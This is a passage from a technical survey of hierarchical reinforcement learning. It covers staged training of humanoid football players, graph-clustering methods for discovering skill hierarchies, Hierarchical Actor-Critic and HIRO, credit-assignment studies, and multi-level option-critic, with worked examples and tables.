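The players at first crowded around the ball and later began to divide the work. By the end of training, a measure of how often only one teammate was near the ball had risen above 0.85, and 6% of touches were passes. Liu and colleagues set up a test in which passing should help, and the player on the ball kicked towards the teammate's side of the pitch 60% of the time, where 50% would suggest no preference. The training did not directly reward teamwork, and adding two rewards that did made the players worse overall.

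Liu and colleagues also trained players without the drill priors, keeping the motor module and the other rewards. In two of three runs, these players moved by rolling on the floor. In the third, they learned to run but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. This is more direct evidence for a middle stage than the grid experiments give for a middle level, because only the priors changed. However, the drills also added 17.5 billion steps of practice.

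By the count used here, the finished player is a two-level agent that learned in three stages. The drill priors influence training but are not part of the final policy, which sends motor intentions straight to the frozen motor module. The policy sends a new intention at every time step, so its decisions last no longer than those of the motor module. People supplied the motion data, the drills, the rewards and the order of the stages, and learning produced the motor module, the drill priors and the football policy.

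### Recent robots

Freezing each part before training the next avoids non-stationarity, but the frozen part can't adapt to what the level above needs. Robotics researchers still use this method, usually with two levels. *HLO-AMP* (2026) describes a humanoid that moves objects. Its lower policy first learns to imitate human motion. The designers then freeze that policy and train an upper policy to command it. To reduce the risk of commands the lower policy can't handle, they convert the upper policy's outputs into a form meant to stay within the range covered in the lower policy's training.

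Descriptions of robot football systems can suggest more levels than there are. *HierKick* (2026) presents a system with three modules, but only two make decisions. A "coach" policy sets accelerations five times a second, and a motion policy controls the body fifty times a second. The third module only locates the ball and the goal in camera images. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026), a real humanoid robot can move, trap, dribble and kick with a single learned policy built on motion patterns from human footballers. The policy receives the choice of skill as a command, so the system has no learned level that decides when to dribble and when to shoot.

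*B-Human '26* (2026) documents three layers on real robots that play in teams of up to eleven. The bottom layer consists of three motion skills learned by reinforcement learning: walking, kicking at different strengths and standing up after a fall. Above it, programmers write each player's individual skills in CABSL, a language for specifying robot behaviour. The top layer is a team-behaviour module that they set up partly through configuration. This reverses the arrangement in Parr and Russell's maze, with learning at the bottom and human design above it. *B-Human '26* acknowledges that the two upper layers resemble systems used in other robot football leagues more than 20 years ago, but the team began using reinforcement learning for all three basic motion skills with its new robots.

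## Hierarchies built from a map of the environment

In a hand-designed hierarchy, a person decides where one subtask ends and the next begins. A program can decide this from a *state transition graph*, a map with one node for each state and an edge wherever a single action can lead from one state to another. A room, for example, is a group of nodes with many edges between them and few leading out. If the program also finds groups of closely connected rooms, and groups of those groups, these groups outline a hierarchy, and nobody has to fix the number of levels in advance.

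### Nested clusters and the skills between them

Evans and Şimşek build their hierarchies by looking for divisions of the graph with high *modularity*. For a division into clusters $c_1, \dots, c_k$, this score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(e_{ii} - \rho\, a_i^2\right)$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the share of all edges with both ends in cluster $i$, and $a_i$ is the share with at least one end there. The first term rewards keeping edges inside clusters. On its own, it would be highest with everything in one cluster, so the second term penalises large clusters. The *resolution parameter* $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

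Take four rooms in a row, each with 2-by-2 cells, and a door between each room and the next. Each room has four edges inside it, and the three doors bring the total to 19. If every room is a cluster, 16 of the 19 edges are internal. The end rooms touch five edges each and the middle rooms six, so with $\rho = 0.3$ the score is

$$\frac{16}{19} - 0.3 \times \frac{5^2 + 6^2 + 6^2 + 5^2}{19^2} \approx 0.74$$

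The same calculation for coarser divisions and other values of $\rho$ gives:

| Division | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single rooms | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Two pairs of rooms | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Everything together | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Finding the best division of a large graph is computationally intractable, so Evans and Şimşek use an approximate method called the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in its own cluster and moves single nodes into neighbouring clusters as long as this raises the score. It then turns each cluster into one node of a smaller graph and repeats the process there, stopping when a round fails to raise the score. Later rounds merge whole clusters, so the divisions are nested.

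Suppose the algorithm has already grouped the cells into rooms. With $\rho = 0.3$, it next joins the two rooms on the left and the two on the right, then stops because joining the two halves would lower the score. With $\rho = 1$ it stops at single rooms, and with $\rho = 0.05$ it continues until all the cells are in one cluster. Lowering $\rho$ therefore adds levels at the top, and Evans and Şimşek found that the levels below generally stay the same.

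Each division then supplies one layer of skills. For every pair of neighbouring clusters, one option can start anywhere in the first cluster and ends when the agent reaches the second. The row of rooms gets six lower skills, one for each direction through each door, and two upper skills, which go from one half to the other. If the agent is in the leftmost room, the upper skill for reaching the right half calls the skill for entering the second room and then the skill for entering the third. Those skills choose the individual moves. A policy on top chooses among the skills, which gives the agent three levels.

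### What the extra layers contributed

Evans and Şimşek tested the method in four grid worlds (Rooms, Grid, Maze and Office), a version of Dietterich's taxi task, and the Tower of Hanoi. The clusters often match divisions that a person might choose. In the taxi task, the top layer has skills for driving to the passenger and picking them up, much like the Get subtask that Dietterich wrote by hand. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving between the largest clusters means moving the largest disc.

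Evans and Şimşek discarded divisions whose clusters averaged fewer than four states. This left their agents with three layers of skills in Rooms and the taxi task and four in Maze, or four and five levels by the count used here. In every environment except the Tower of Hanoi, these agents learned clearly faster than agents with skills from five other graph-based methods, and faster than a flat agent. In the Tower of Hanoi, none of the hierarchical agents did much better than the flat one. In a two-floor office with 2,537 states, some of the competing agents learned nothing. Evans and Şimşek also computed hierarchies for offices with up to a thousand floors and about a million states, where the number of skill layers rose slowly to eight. But the two-floor office is the largest environment in which they report how well an agent learned.

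The competing methods had only one layer of skills, so comparing them with the full hierarchy doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of having different skills. Evans and Şimşek ran a further experiment in Rooms, the taxi task and Maze to separate the two. They gave one agent the same skills as the full hierarchy but made each skill choose primitive actions directly, so the agent had only two levels. It learned more slowly than the full hierarchy. Agents with any single layer of the skills also learned more slowly than the full hierarchy, though faster than the flat agent.

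This is good evidence that nesting helps, because both agents could choose from the same set of skills. The benefit probably doesn't come from a shorter horizon, since the top policy has the same choices either way. Evans and Şimşek had predicted the result, reasoning that a nested agent can learn from every lower skill it calls while a higher one is running. However, all the agents received their skills ready-made, so the learning curves don't include the work of acquiring them. The experiment also compares only the full stack with a single layer, so it doesn't show whether three layers of skills are better than two.

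### Earlier ways of finding levels

*Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (Bouvrie and Maggioni, 2012) builds several levels of abstraction by repeatedly dividing the states into clusters. It is an exception to Evans and Şimşek's description of earlier graph-based methods as producing a single layer of skills. The method looks for *bottlenecks*, states such as doorways that connect one cluster to another. It then makes a smaller decision problem whose only states are the bottlenecks and whose actions are policies for getting from one to the next. This smaller problem is also a Markov decision process, so the method can compress it in the same way. Silver and Ciosek's option models can also be stacked in levels, but they start from subgoals that a person supplies.

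Bouvrie and Maggioni use the levels for planning. They solve the coarsest problem first and pass its solution down, then go back and forth between neighbouring levels until the values settle. They proved that one such algorithm converges to the best policy for the original problem. If clusters stay about the same size at every level, each iteration takes time roughly proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ states, whereas solving for all the values at once takes time proportional to $n^3$. This scaling depends on the environment having bottlenecks at every scale.

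Hengst (2002), in *Discovering Hierarchy in Reinforcement Learning with HEXQ*, built the hierarchy from the variables that describe a state instead of the connections between whole states. HEXQ orders the variables by how often they change and builds the lowest level from the fastest one. Hengst's *Variable Resolution Hierarchical RL* gives the example of a building with ten floors, 25 rooms on each floor and nine positions in each room. The position changes most often and the floor least often. Since moving around works the same way in every room, HEXQ learns it once, with a separate policy for each way out. The next level deals with the 250 rooms and the top level with the ten floors. The agent stores 1,306 values, compared with 13,500 for a flat agent.

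For a Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, HEXQ finds seven levels, one per disc. It stores 342 values where a flat agent needs 13,122, but its decisions are slow with this many levels. Like MAXQ, HEXQ adds up values from all the levels below before it chooses, which means searching 279,936 values in this puzzle. Hengst proposes searching only the top levels. The resulting decisions are just as good in the puzzle, but in the building they may send the agent to the wrong bank of lifts. HEXQ also needs someone to describe the state with variables that separate as neatly as these, which is hard for camera images.

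### The skill-symbol loop

The Louvain skills act over longer and longer stretches, but the policies that choose them still use the full state. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) proposed building a new, smaller description of the state each time the agent acquires new skills.

A *symbol* here is a name for a set of states. To check whether a sequence of skills will work, an agent needs to know where each skill can start and where it may end. The plan is sound if each skill can start in every state where the previous one may end. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez earlier proved that symbols for these sets of start and end states are both necessary and sufficient for planning with the skills. The skills therefore determine which symbols the agent needs. In the simplest case, where each skill ends in the same set of states wherever it began,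 $n$ skills need only $2n$ symbols.

Once the agent has the symbols, it can treat them as the states of a new problem and the skills as its actions. It can then look for longer skills in this problem, build symbols for those, and so on. Konidaris illustrates the loop with a robot that has to move an apple between two boxes:

1. The robot starts with five motor skills. Two of them move its gripper above one box or the other, and the rest position the gripper around the apple, grasp it and release it. The symbols for these skills include whether the gripper is above a given box, but no joint angles.
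2. In this smaller problem, the robot finds that positioning the gripper is always followed by grasping, and replaces the two skills with one called *grab-apple*. It no longer needs a symbol for having the gripper in position.
3. It then finds a skill that takes the apple from whichever box it is in and moves it to the other. The only symbols left are "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2".

The apple example is a thought experiment, but Konidaris also ran a planner on the taxi task, with hand-designed skills at each level. The original problem has 650 states. Skills for driving to each of the four depots reduce it to 20 states, and skills for delivering the passenger to each depot reduce it to four. The planner starts with the four-state problem and moves down a level whenever the current one cannot express the request.

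| Request | States at the level used | Hierarchy | Skills, but full state | Flat planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger to the red depot | 4 | under 1 ms | 770 ms | 1,423 ms |
| Passenger to the red depot, taxi to the yellow depot | 20 | 11 ms | 1,011 ms | 1,767 ms |
| Passenger to a square without a depot | 650 | 1,343 ms | 1,174 ms | 1,315 ms |

Adding the skills without changing the description of the state cut planning time by less than half on the first two requests. Nearly all the remaining savings came from the smaller state spaces, so the result supports state abstraction more than longer actions. The 20-state problem already brought planning down to about 11 ms, which suggests the four-state problem saved only a few milliseconds more. For the third request, the hierarchy was slightly slower than the flat planner, because neither of the upper levels has a symbol for that square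 and the planner had to rule both out first. Konidaris concludes that deeper hierarchies are not necessarily better, and a new level has to be much smaller than the one below and likely to solve the tasks the agent will face.

Konidaris leaves open how the agent should find its skills at each iteration of the loop. *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a system that partly solves this problem. The system explores to learn new skills, uses them to reach less familiar states, and rebuilds its symbols from sensor data recorded before and after each skill runs. Its skills and symbols keep growing together, but it has only one set of low-level skills and one abstract description above them.

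### When the agent has no map

The Louvain agents had the complete graph of every environment before they started learning their tasks. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to build the graph by exploring, which is one of the things the hierarchy is supposed to make easier. For example, an agent that rarely gets through the first door has no graph of the rooms beyond it.

Evans and Şimşek built the graph gradually in Rooms. The agent began with no skills and revised its hierarchy five times during its first 5,000 steps. It learned much faster than the flat agent and only slightly more slowly than an agent given the full graph at the start. During a random walk, the hierarchy had two layers of skills after 30 states, three after 60 and five once the agent had observed every possible move. These results are encouraging, but a random walk can cover all of Rooms. *Identifying Multi-Level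 Behaviour Hierarchies Using Modularity Maximisation* (2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by Şimşek, still presents its work on gradually building hierarchies as a foundation for later agents.

In a continuous environment, the designer must also decide what counts as a node. For a task in which a ball rolls around obstacles, Evans and Şimşek sampled 4,000 positions and linked each to its ten nearest neighbours. The Louvain algorithm found three sensible layers of clusters, but Evans and Şimşek do not report any agent learning with them. Straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which positions connect on an open table, but a poor one for camera images or for positions on opposite sides of a wall. *NBDI* (2025), which extracts skills from demonstrations, notes that methods based on graph partitioning and similar ideas often struggle in large or continuous state spaces. Yang and Maggioni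 assume finite sets of states and actions, but expect that an extension to continuous ones would be straightforward.

Building the graph from recorded experience avoids the need for exploration. *Structural Information-based Hierarchical Diffusion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups the states in past trajectories into a tree of nested communities, choosing groups that shorten the description of a random walk on the graph. It uses this tree to set the scales of a hierarchy of diffusion models, which generate behaviour by gradually removing noise. The tree can have several levels, but it covers only states that appear in the recordings.

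*Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World* (Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues, 2025) extends graph-based skills to images without recordings. The nodes of its graph are the end points of skills instead of single states. The agent plans a route through the graph to a promising node near the edge of what it knows, explores from there, and creates a new skill whose target is the most novel state it found. On puzzles with image observations, it learned faster than a flat agent and a novelty-seeking agent. Without planning, it failed one puzzle with a key and a locked door. The graph has only one layer of skills, with a planner above it. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) criticises earlier versions of this approach for assuming that the abstract states are discrete.

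In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) train a neural network to approximate the smoothest functions on the graph, those that change least from one step to the next, without storing the graph itself. For each function, their agent, Wayfarer, learns one skill that increases the function's value and one that decreases it. In the row of four rooms, the smoothest function that is not constant would rise from the leftmost room to the rightmost, changing most at the doors, so the two skills would be walking right and walking left. Wayfarer learns the functions, the skills and the game at the same time, directly from the screen.

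Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty. It outperformed two established agents that also learn without a world model, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which uses one. In *Private Eye*, the agent learned a skill for reaching an important item that takes about 600 correct primitive actions to obtain. Compared with a version without skills, the full agent's median score across the ten games was about 2.5 times as high and its mean about 1.2 times as high.

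These environments are much larger than those in which Evans and Şimşek's agents learned, but Wayfarer has only two levels. A single policy chooses among skills and primitive actions, and the skills choose primitive actions directly. Evans and Şimşek had pointed out that it is unclear how to arrange such skills into several levels, because the functions behind them do not nest as clusters do. They suggest instead building the graph from learned abstract states, so that the Louvain algorithm could divide it as before.

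## Three levels of goal-setting policies trained together

In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the method behind the three-level ant described earlier, all levels start untrained and learn at the same time. Levy and colleagues describe the agents in their 2019 version of the method as the first to learn three levels this way in tasks with continuous states and actions. By contrast, the agents that used the Louvain algorithm started their tasks with finished skills, and the designers of the humanoid footballers froze each stage before training the next.

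### Why levels that learn together disturb one another

When levels learn together, every upper level faces the non-stationarity described earlier. Its transition function, which gives the probability of ending in each state after each action, changes as the policies below it learn. Level 2's transition function depends on the policy at level 1, and level 3's depends on the policies at levels 1 and 2. For example, if the top level sets a subgoal in the far room, the ant may miss it because it can't walk or because the middle level steers it into a wall. The same subgoal can therefore lead to a different result when either lower policy changes.

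Exploration has a similar effect even when no policy is changing, because each level has to try random actions to learn. In Levy and colleagues' robots, each level normally makes a completely random choice 20% of the time and adds noise to the rest. If a policy has one level below it, there is therefore a 20% chance at any moment that the lower level's current choice is completely random. With two levels below, the chance that at least one of their current choices is completely random is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%.

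This is a particular problem for *off-policy* methods, which need less new data because they learn from stored experience produced by older policies. If the ant once fell over on its way to the doorway, the stored record makes the doorway look like a bad subgoal, even after the ant has learned to walk there.

Options can suffer from a related problem. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that learn from experience where each option may start. An option that is still poorly trained fails from many states, so the agent no longer starts it there, and the option gets no practice where it most needs to improve.

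The simplest remedy is to train one level at a time. Levy and colleagues cite a 1991 method by Schmidhuber that supports many levels but trains them in order from the bottom up. The drawback is that a level can't start training until the one below it is trained.

### Nested policies and hindsight

Each level of Hierarchical Actor-Critic has an *actor* network that chooses actions and a *critic* network that estimates how good those actions are. As in the ant example, each actor above the bottom one outputs a subgoal for the level below.

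Every level has at most $H$ attempts to reach its goal. When it succeeds or runs out of attempts, the level above sets a new subgoal. If the agent reaches a higher level's goal, that level and all the levels below it stop. With $H = 10$, a top-level decision in a three-level agent can cover up to 100 primitive actions.

The method trains each level as if the levels below it were already optimal. Optimal lower levels would reach any subgoal within their range, so an upper level's transition function would stay fixed. The agent doesn't have optimal lower levels, but it can produce much of the training data that they would generate.

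Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a two-level robot that must reach a yellow flag, with $H = 5$. The robot starts in state $s_0$, and its upper level sets the subgoal $g_0$. The lower level issues five motor commands, misses $g_0$ and ends in $s_1$ instead. After five such subgoals, the robot is in $s_5$, still short of the flag. This failed episode yields three kinds of training data.

*Hindsight actions* replace the subgoal that the upper level chose with the state that the robot reached. The first record therefore lists $s_1$ as both the chosen subgoal and the state reached, as if an optimal lower level had carried out the choice. The reward is 0 if the robot has reached the goal and −1 otherwise, whatever path it took. The upper level can learn from this record even if the lower policy later changes completely.

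*Hindsight goals* create examples of success from failed attempts. The robot never reached the flag, so every reward so far is −1. The method copies the records and replaces the flag with a state that the robot did reach, such as $s_5$, so the last decision in the copy earns a reward of 0. It does the same at the lower level. If $s_1$ becomes the goal of the first five commands there, the fifth command succeeds. This extends Hindsight Experience Replay, an existing technique for flat agents, to every level of the hierarchy.

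*Subgoal tests* are needed because hindsight actions contain only subgoals that the robot reached within five commands. Without tests, the upper critic would have no data on more distant subgoals and might assign them high values by accident. The method tests 30% of subgoals. During a test, all the levels below follow their current policies without exploration noise, and the method applies a penalty of $-H$ if they miss the subgoal. In the example, the robot is in $s_2$ when the upper level sets a distant subgoal $g_2$. The robot only gets as far as $s_3$, so the penalty is −5.

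| Upper-level record | Start | Action | End | Goal | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_1$ | Flag | −1 | $\gamma$ |
| Hindsight goal, first decision | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_5$ | −1 | $\gamma$ |
| Hindsight goal, last decision | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_5$ | $s_5$ | 0 | 0 |
| Failed subgoal test | $s_2$ | $g_2$ | $s_3$ | Flag | −5 | 0 |

Without discounting, the route from $s_0$ to $s_5$ has a return of −4, because the reward is −1 for each of the first four decisions and 0 for the last. A penalty of −5 therefore gives a failed subgoal a lower value than even the longest route the level could complete. The discount of 0 excludes the value of $s_3$ from the calculation, so it doesn't matter where the lower policy left the robot.

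A subgoal may also be close enough for a good lower policy to reach but too hard for the current one. Its estimated value then falls between the value from hindsight data and the value from tests. Suppose hindsight data give −1, tests give −5, and there are nine hindsight records for every test. The estimate is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-5) = -1.4$. The upper level will choose an equally short route that the robot can already manage over this subgoal, but it will still choose the subgoal over a route worth −2. *HAC Explore* (2021), which extends the method, describes this as learning in a weighted average of two decision problems, one with optimal lower levels and one with the present ones.

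Levy and colleagues tested this design on three-level agents. Without subgoal tests, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. Penalising every miss, including misses while the lower levels were exploring, also gave significantly worse results. Levy and colleagues suggest that this made the upper levels too cautious. Noise makes distant subgoals harder to hit, so the upper levels favoured nearby ones, which require longer sequences of decisions.

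The method extends easily to a third level because a top-level hindsight action needs only the state the agent reached at the end of the decision, however many policies helped it get there. But the top level still depends on the lower ones. An ant that can't yet walk reaches only states near its starting point, so its top level has no hindsight data about distant subgoals until the lower levels improve.

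### HIRO's way of correcting old experience

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) presented a different solution for agents with two levels, called HIRO, in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that the 2017 version of Hierarchical Actor-Critic ignored non-stationarity. HIRO's upper policy sets a new subgoal, which is a desired change in the state, after a fixed number of steps. The lower policy receives a reward at every step based on how close it is to the subgoal.

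Suppose the upper policy once asked the ant to go two metres east, and the untrained lower policy took it one metre north. HIRO changes the stored record to use whichever of ten candidate subgoals would make the *current* lower policy most likely to repeat the old motor commands. The candidates are the original subgoal, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.

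HIRO therefore evaluates subgoals by what the lower policy currently does, while Hierarchical Actor-Critic mostly evaluates them by what a perfect lower policy would do. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's upper policy may be unable to learn anything useful until its lower policy settles. HIRO's correction would also be harder to apply to a third level, because the top level would have to find subgoals that explain the middle level's past choices, which the correction also changes.

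Nachum and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much non-stationarity matters in practice. After up to 10 million steps, HIRO's best policies succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% in a task where the ant must push a block aside, and 66% in one where it must push a block into a chasm and cross over it. An agent without the correction could do quite well, but did clearly worse on the two block tasks. Training the lower policy first and then freezing it hurt performance in the harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages. It helped in a simpler apple-gathering task, where the ant needs much the same movements throughout. So training levels together may be worthwhile mainly when the lower level has to keep learning new behaviour as the agent reaches new places.

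Levy and colleagues compared HIRO with a two-level version of their method on balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and moving an ant to a target. Their method did significantly better on all three. But HIRO doesn't use hindsight goals, which help when rewards are rare, so the result doesn't show which way of handling non-stationarity is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) more directly compared the ways of rewriting old subgoals, on a U-shaped ant maze with at least five runs each. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's worked better. Nachum and colleagues found that giving the lower policy randomly chosen goals in hindsight helped at first, but performance soon levelled off.

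### One, two and three levels compared

The main evidence for a third level comes from Levy and colleagues' comparison of agents with one, two and three levels. They used grid worlds, with 50 trials per agent, and four simulated control tasks, with at least seven trials each: the pendulum, the robot arm, the ant moving to a target, and an ant crossing four rooms. In every task, three levels did better than two, and two did better than one. The flat agents also used hindsight goals, so those alone can't explain why the hierarchies did better.

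*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018), an earlier version of the work, illustrates where the speed-up may come from. An agent has to walk from square 1 to square 5 in a row of five squares. Suppose it moves right every time, and each subgoal allows two moves. A flat Q-learner gets its only reward on arriving at square 5, so after one episode it has learned only the move from 4 to 5. It learns one more move per episode, so it needs four episodes in all.

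In the same first episode, the lower level of a two-level agent learns to go from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, because hindsight turns squares 3 and 5 into goals. The upper level learns that square 5 is a good subgoal from square 3. In the second episode, the lower level learns the remaining moves and the upper level learns to go to 3 first. The agent has the full solution by the third move of that episode.

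Levy and colleagues then ran real agents that explored for themselves on a row of nine squares, with 50 trials each. A three-level agent came close to a 100% success rate after three episodes, while a flat agent took eight episodes.

These results show that three levels can learn together, and the three-level agents consistently did better than the two-level ones. But the researchers chose the number of levels, the value of $H$, the rate of subgoal tests and how close the agent must get to a subgoal for it to count. They also gave the three-level robots fewer attempts per subgoal than the two-level ones, and each extra level added an actor and a critic, so the agents differed in more than depth.

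The subgoals are also full states, so the agent has to find useful ones among all possible joint angles and velocities. The agents could pursue different goals, but Levy and colleagues didn't test whether a trained hierarchy transfers to a new environment or body.

### Credit assignment on its own

Reviewers of the 2019 version asked what the additional levels contributed. One possibility is *credit assignment*, working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. To isolate it, *Hierarchical Multistep and Q(λ)* (de Vries, 2021) studied the tabular version of the method, which stores a separate value for every combination of state, action and goal, and so can't generalise from one state to another. De Vries also restricted deliberate random exploration to the bottom level.

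A flat agent can also carry rewards back over many steps at once, using *multi-step returns*. But if it is learning the best policy while exploring, it has to cut an update short wherever it took an action that policy would not have chosen. Suppose an agent on a grid picks one of the four directions at random a quarter of the time and otherwise follows its best policy. It departs from that policy on about 19% of steps, so only about 15% of nine-step stretches need no cut.

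An upper level avoids this problem. If the agent wandered from one cell to another in nine steps, a top level with a range of nine steps can treat the whole path, including detours, as one action. The tabular method updates this way after every step, for every recent state within range.

De Vries compared one, two and three levels on six grids, with three attempts per subgoal and 100 repetitions. With multi-step returns, adding levels improved results in most environments. The main exception was an open 20-by-20 grid, where hierarchical agents did markedly worse in some settings. On both open grids, extra levels also seemed to hinder agents that carried rewards back to the start of the episode. De Vries suspects that the agents stuck too rigidly to bad subgoals. Letting them abandon a subgoal when a better one appeared could ease the problem at test time, as it did in Dietterich's taxi task.

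De Vries also found that learning in these grids was slower and more variable with Levy and colleagues' reward of −1 per step than with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The method may therefore be able to perform better than it did in the original tabular results.

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) is a larger study that tested up to four levels with 200 random seeds. Performance improved almost steadily as levels were added, although flat agents that carried rewards furthest back were competitive, especially in small environments. When the researchers made agents with one, two and three levels all carry rewards back nine steps, the hierarchical agents still did better, so their advantage doesn't come only from carrying rewards further back.

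However, the hierarchical agents often took longer to find the goal in the first place. With three-step returns, the average length of the first training episode was:

| Levels | Open 20-by-20 grid | 10-by-10 maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,064 steps | 2,493 steps |
| 2 | 5,176 steps | 5,000 steps |
| 3 | 8,010 steps | 2,573 steps |
| 4 | 6,563 steps | 1,681 steps |

De Vries and colleagues attribute the delays to successful learning at the lower levels. Before the first reward, the top level picks subgoals at random, while the levels below quickly become good at reaching the states they have practised. The agent then reliably reaches subgoals that don't help with the task and spends more of its time in familiar states.

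A longer range also makes the top level's choice harder. On an open grid, an agent has 24 other cells within three moves but 180 within nine. A third level therefore makes fewer decisions but has many more options for each one. The researchers reduced this difficulty by allowing only subgoals within range, which requires some knowledge of the grid's layout.

To remove differences in exploration, de Vries and colleagues also trained all the agents on experience collected by a flat policy. Hierarchy still helped, but the benefit seemed to weaken with each additional level. This suggests some of the third level's advantage in the main experiment came from the different experience it produced rather than better credit assignment. The tabular method is also impractical for larger problems because it needs a separate policy for every possible goal at each level.

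### Later work

Results from 2017 to 2019 showed that three levels could learn together, but much of the later work on goal-setting policies addresses other weaknesses or uses only two levels. *HAC Explore*, for example, adds a reward for reaching novel states, so the agent keeps exploring when the task provides little guidance.

Another weakness is that a policy rewarded for reaching each subgoal quickly may make the next one impossible to reach, for example by running into a doorway too fast to turn. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in *A tale of two goals*, studied this problem in navigation and pole-balancing tasks where the sequence of subgoals was given. In most cases, policies learned faster and more stably when they received the next two subgoals instead of one. In a three-level agent, the problem could occur both between the middle level's subgoals and between the top level's.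 Subgoals that specify the whole state, including speed, could prevent it but would be harder to reach.

Learning from a fixed set of recordings avoids much of the non-stationarity. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes several such two-level methods, including HIQL, that clearly outperform flat policies. HIQL trains its upper policy to output the state reached a fixed number of steps later in a recording, giving more weight to recordings that show better progress. Like a hindsight action, this target doesn't depend on how well the lower policy currently performs. In principle, the idea could extend to more than two levels, but the paper instead distils the hierarchy into a flat policy.

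In robotics, *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports that most hierarchical systems still train their two levels independently. Other systems add a model to connect the levels or train them on a shared representation. Klissarov and colleagues consider non-stationarity a fundamental challenge that researchers still understand poorly in theory and in experiments. In work on world models, Zhang and colleagues have trained stacks of predictors both jointly and one level at a time.

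## Skills made of other skills, learned from reward alone

In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, every level has its own goal and earns a reward for reaching it. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers also tried to build hierarchies from options, without such goals. They adjusted every part of every option to increase the task's reward, so the designer had to choose only the number of levels and options.

### Option-critic

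*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents a method that learns skills, called options, from reward alone, with the standard two levels. Every option can start in any state. The method trains all the policies and stopping rules together from scratch, while a critic estimates how much reward will follow each choice.

Training follows the *gradient* of the expected reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases it fastest. For an option's policy, this means making an action more likely when the critic gives it a high value. For a stopping rule, the gradient depends on the *advantage* of continuing:

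$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,o)$ is the value of continuing with option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of letting the upper policy choose again. If continuing is worth 4 and choosing again is worth 5, the advantage is −1, and the update makes the option more likely to stop in that state.

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic on the four-room grid, moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. Over 350 runs, it learned the first task about as fast as flat agents and recovered faster after the move. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked these as useful. On three of four Atari games, an agent with eight options beat DQN, an early flat deep-learning agent. Unlike MAXQ and the hierarchies of machines, option-critic has no guarantee of convergence, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*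 (2025) notes.

### Adding more levels

Riemer and colleagues extended the method to any number of levels and called the result hierarchical option-critic. An agent with $N$ levels has $N$ policies. The top policy picks a high-level option from the state alone. Each policy below it receives the state and all the options running above it, and picks a lower-level option or, at the bottom level, a primitive action. In a tall building, for example, a high-level option might come to represent "go up", and a lower one "cross this floor to the stairs".

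Options stop from the bottom up. After each primitive action, the agent checks whether the lowest option should stop. It checks each higher option only if the one below it has stopped. An option therefore lasts at least as long as any option it calls.

Riemer and colleagues proved a gradient theorem for the policies and another for the stopping rules. With levels counted from the bottom, let $o_1$ be the primitive action and $o_\ell$ the option that the policy at level $\ell$ has picked. The gradient for that policy's parameters $\theta_\ell$ is

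$$\sum_{s,\,o_{>\ell}} \mu(s,o_{>\ell}) \sum_{o_\ell} \frac{\partial \pi_\ell(o_\ell \mid s, o_{>\ell})}{\partial \theta_\ell}\, Q(s, o_{\geq \ell})$$

The weight $\mu$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ with the options $o_{>\ell}$ running above, counting later visits less. In words, each policy should make choices more likely if they lead to more reward, given the options above it.

If $\beta_\ell$ is the probability that option $o_\ell$ stops, the gradient for the parameters $\phi_\ell$ of its stopping rule is

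$$-\sum_{s,\,o_{\geq 2}} \mu(s,o_{\geq 2}) \left[\,\prod_{i=2}^{\ell-1} \beta_i(s,o_{\geq i})\right] \frac{\partial \beta_\ell(s,o_{\geq \ell})}{\partial \phi_\ell}\, A(s,o_{\geq \ell})$$

As in option-critic, an option should become more likely to stop where continuing has a negative advantage. With more levels, the advantage must also account for the chance that the options above stop. Suppose continuing a low-level option is worth 5, choosing a new low-level option under the same high-level one is worth 6, and choosing new options at both levels is worth 8. If the high-level option stops with probability 0.25, stopping the low-level option is worth $0.25 \times 8 + 0.75 \times 6 = 6.5$, so the advantage of continuing is $5 - 6.5 = -1.5$.

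The product in square brackets is the probability that all the lower options stop, which is the only case in which the agent consults the stopping rule of $o_\ell$. If every option stops with probability 0.2 when consulted, a four-level agent has these weights:

| Stopping rule | Weight in the gradient | Times consulted in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest option | 1 | 1,000 |
| Middle option | 0.2 | 200 |
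| Highest option | 0.04 | 40 |

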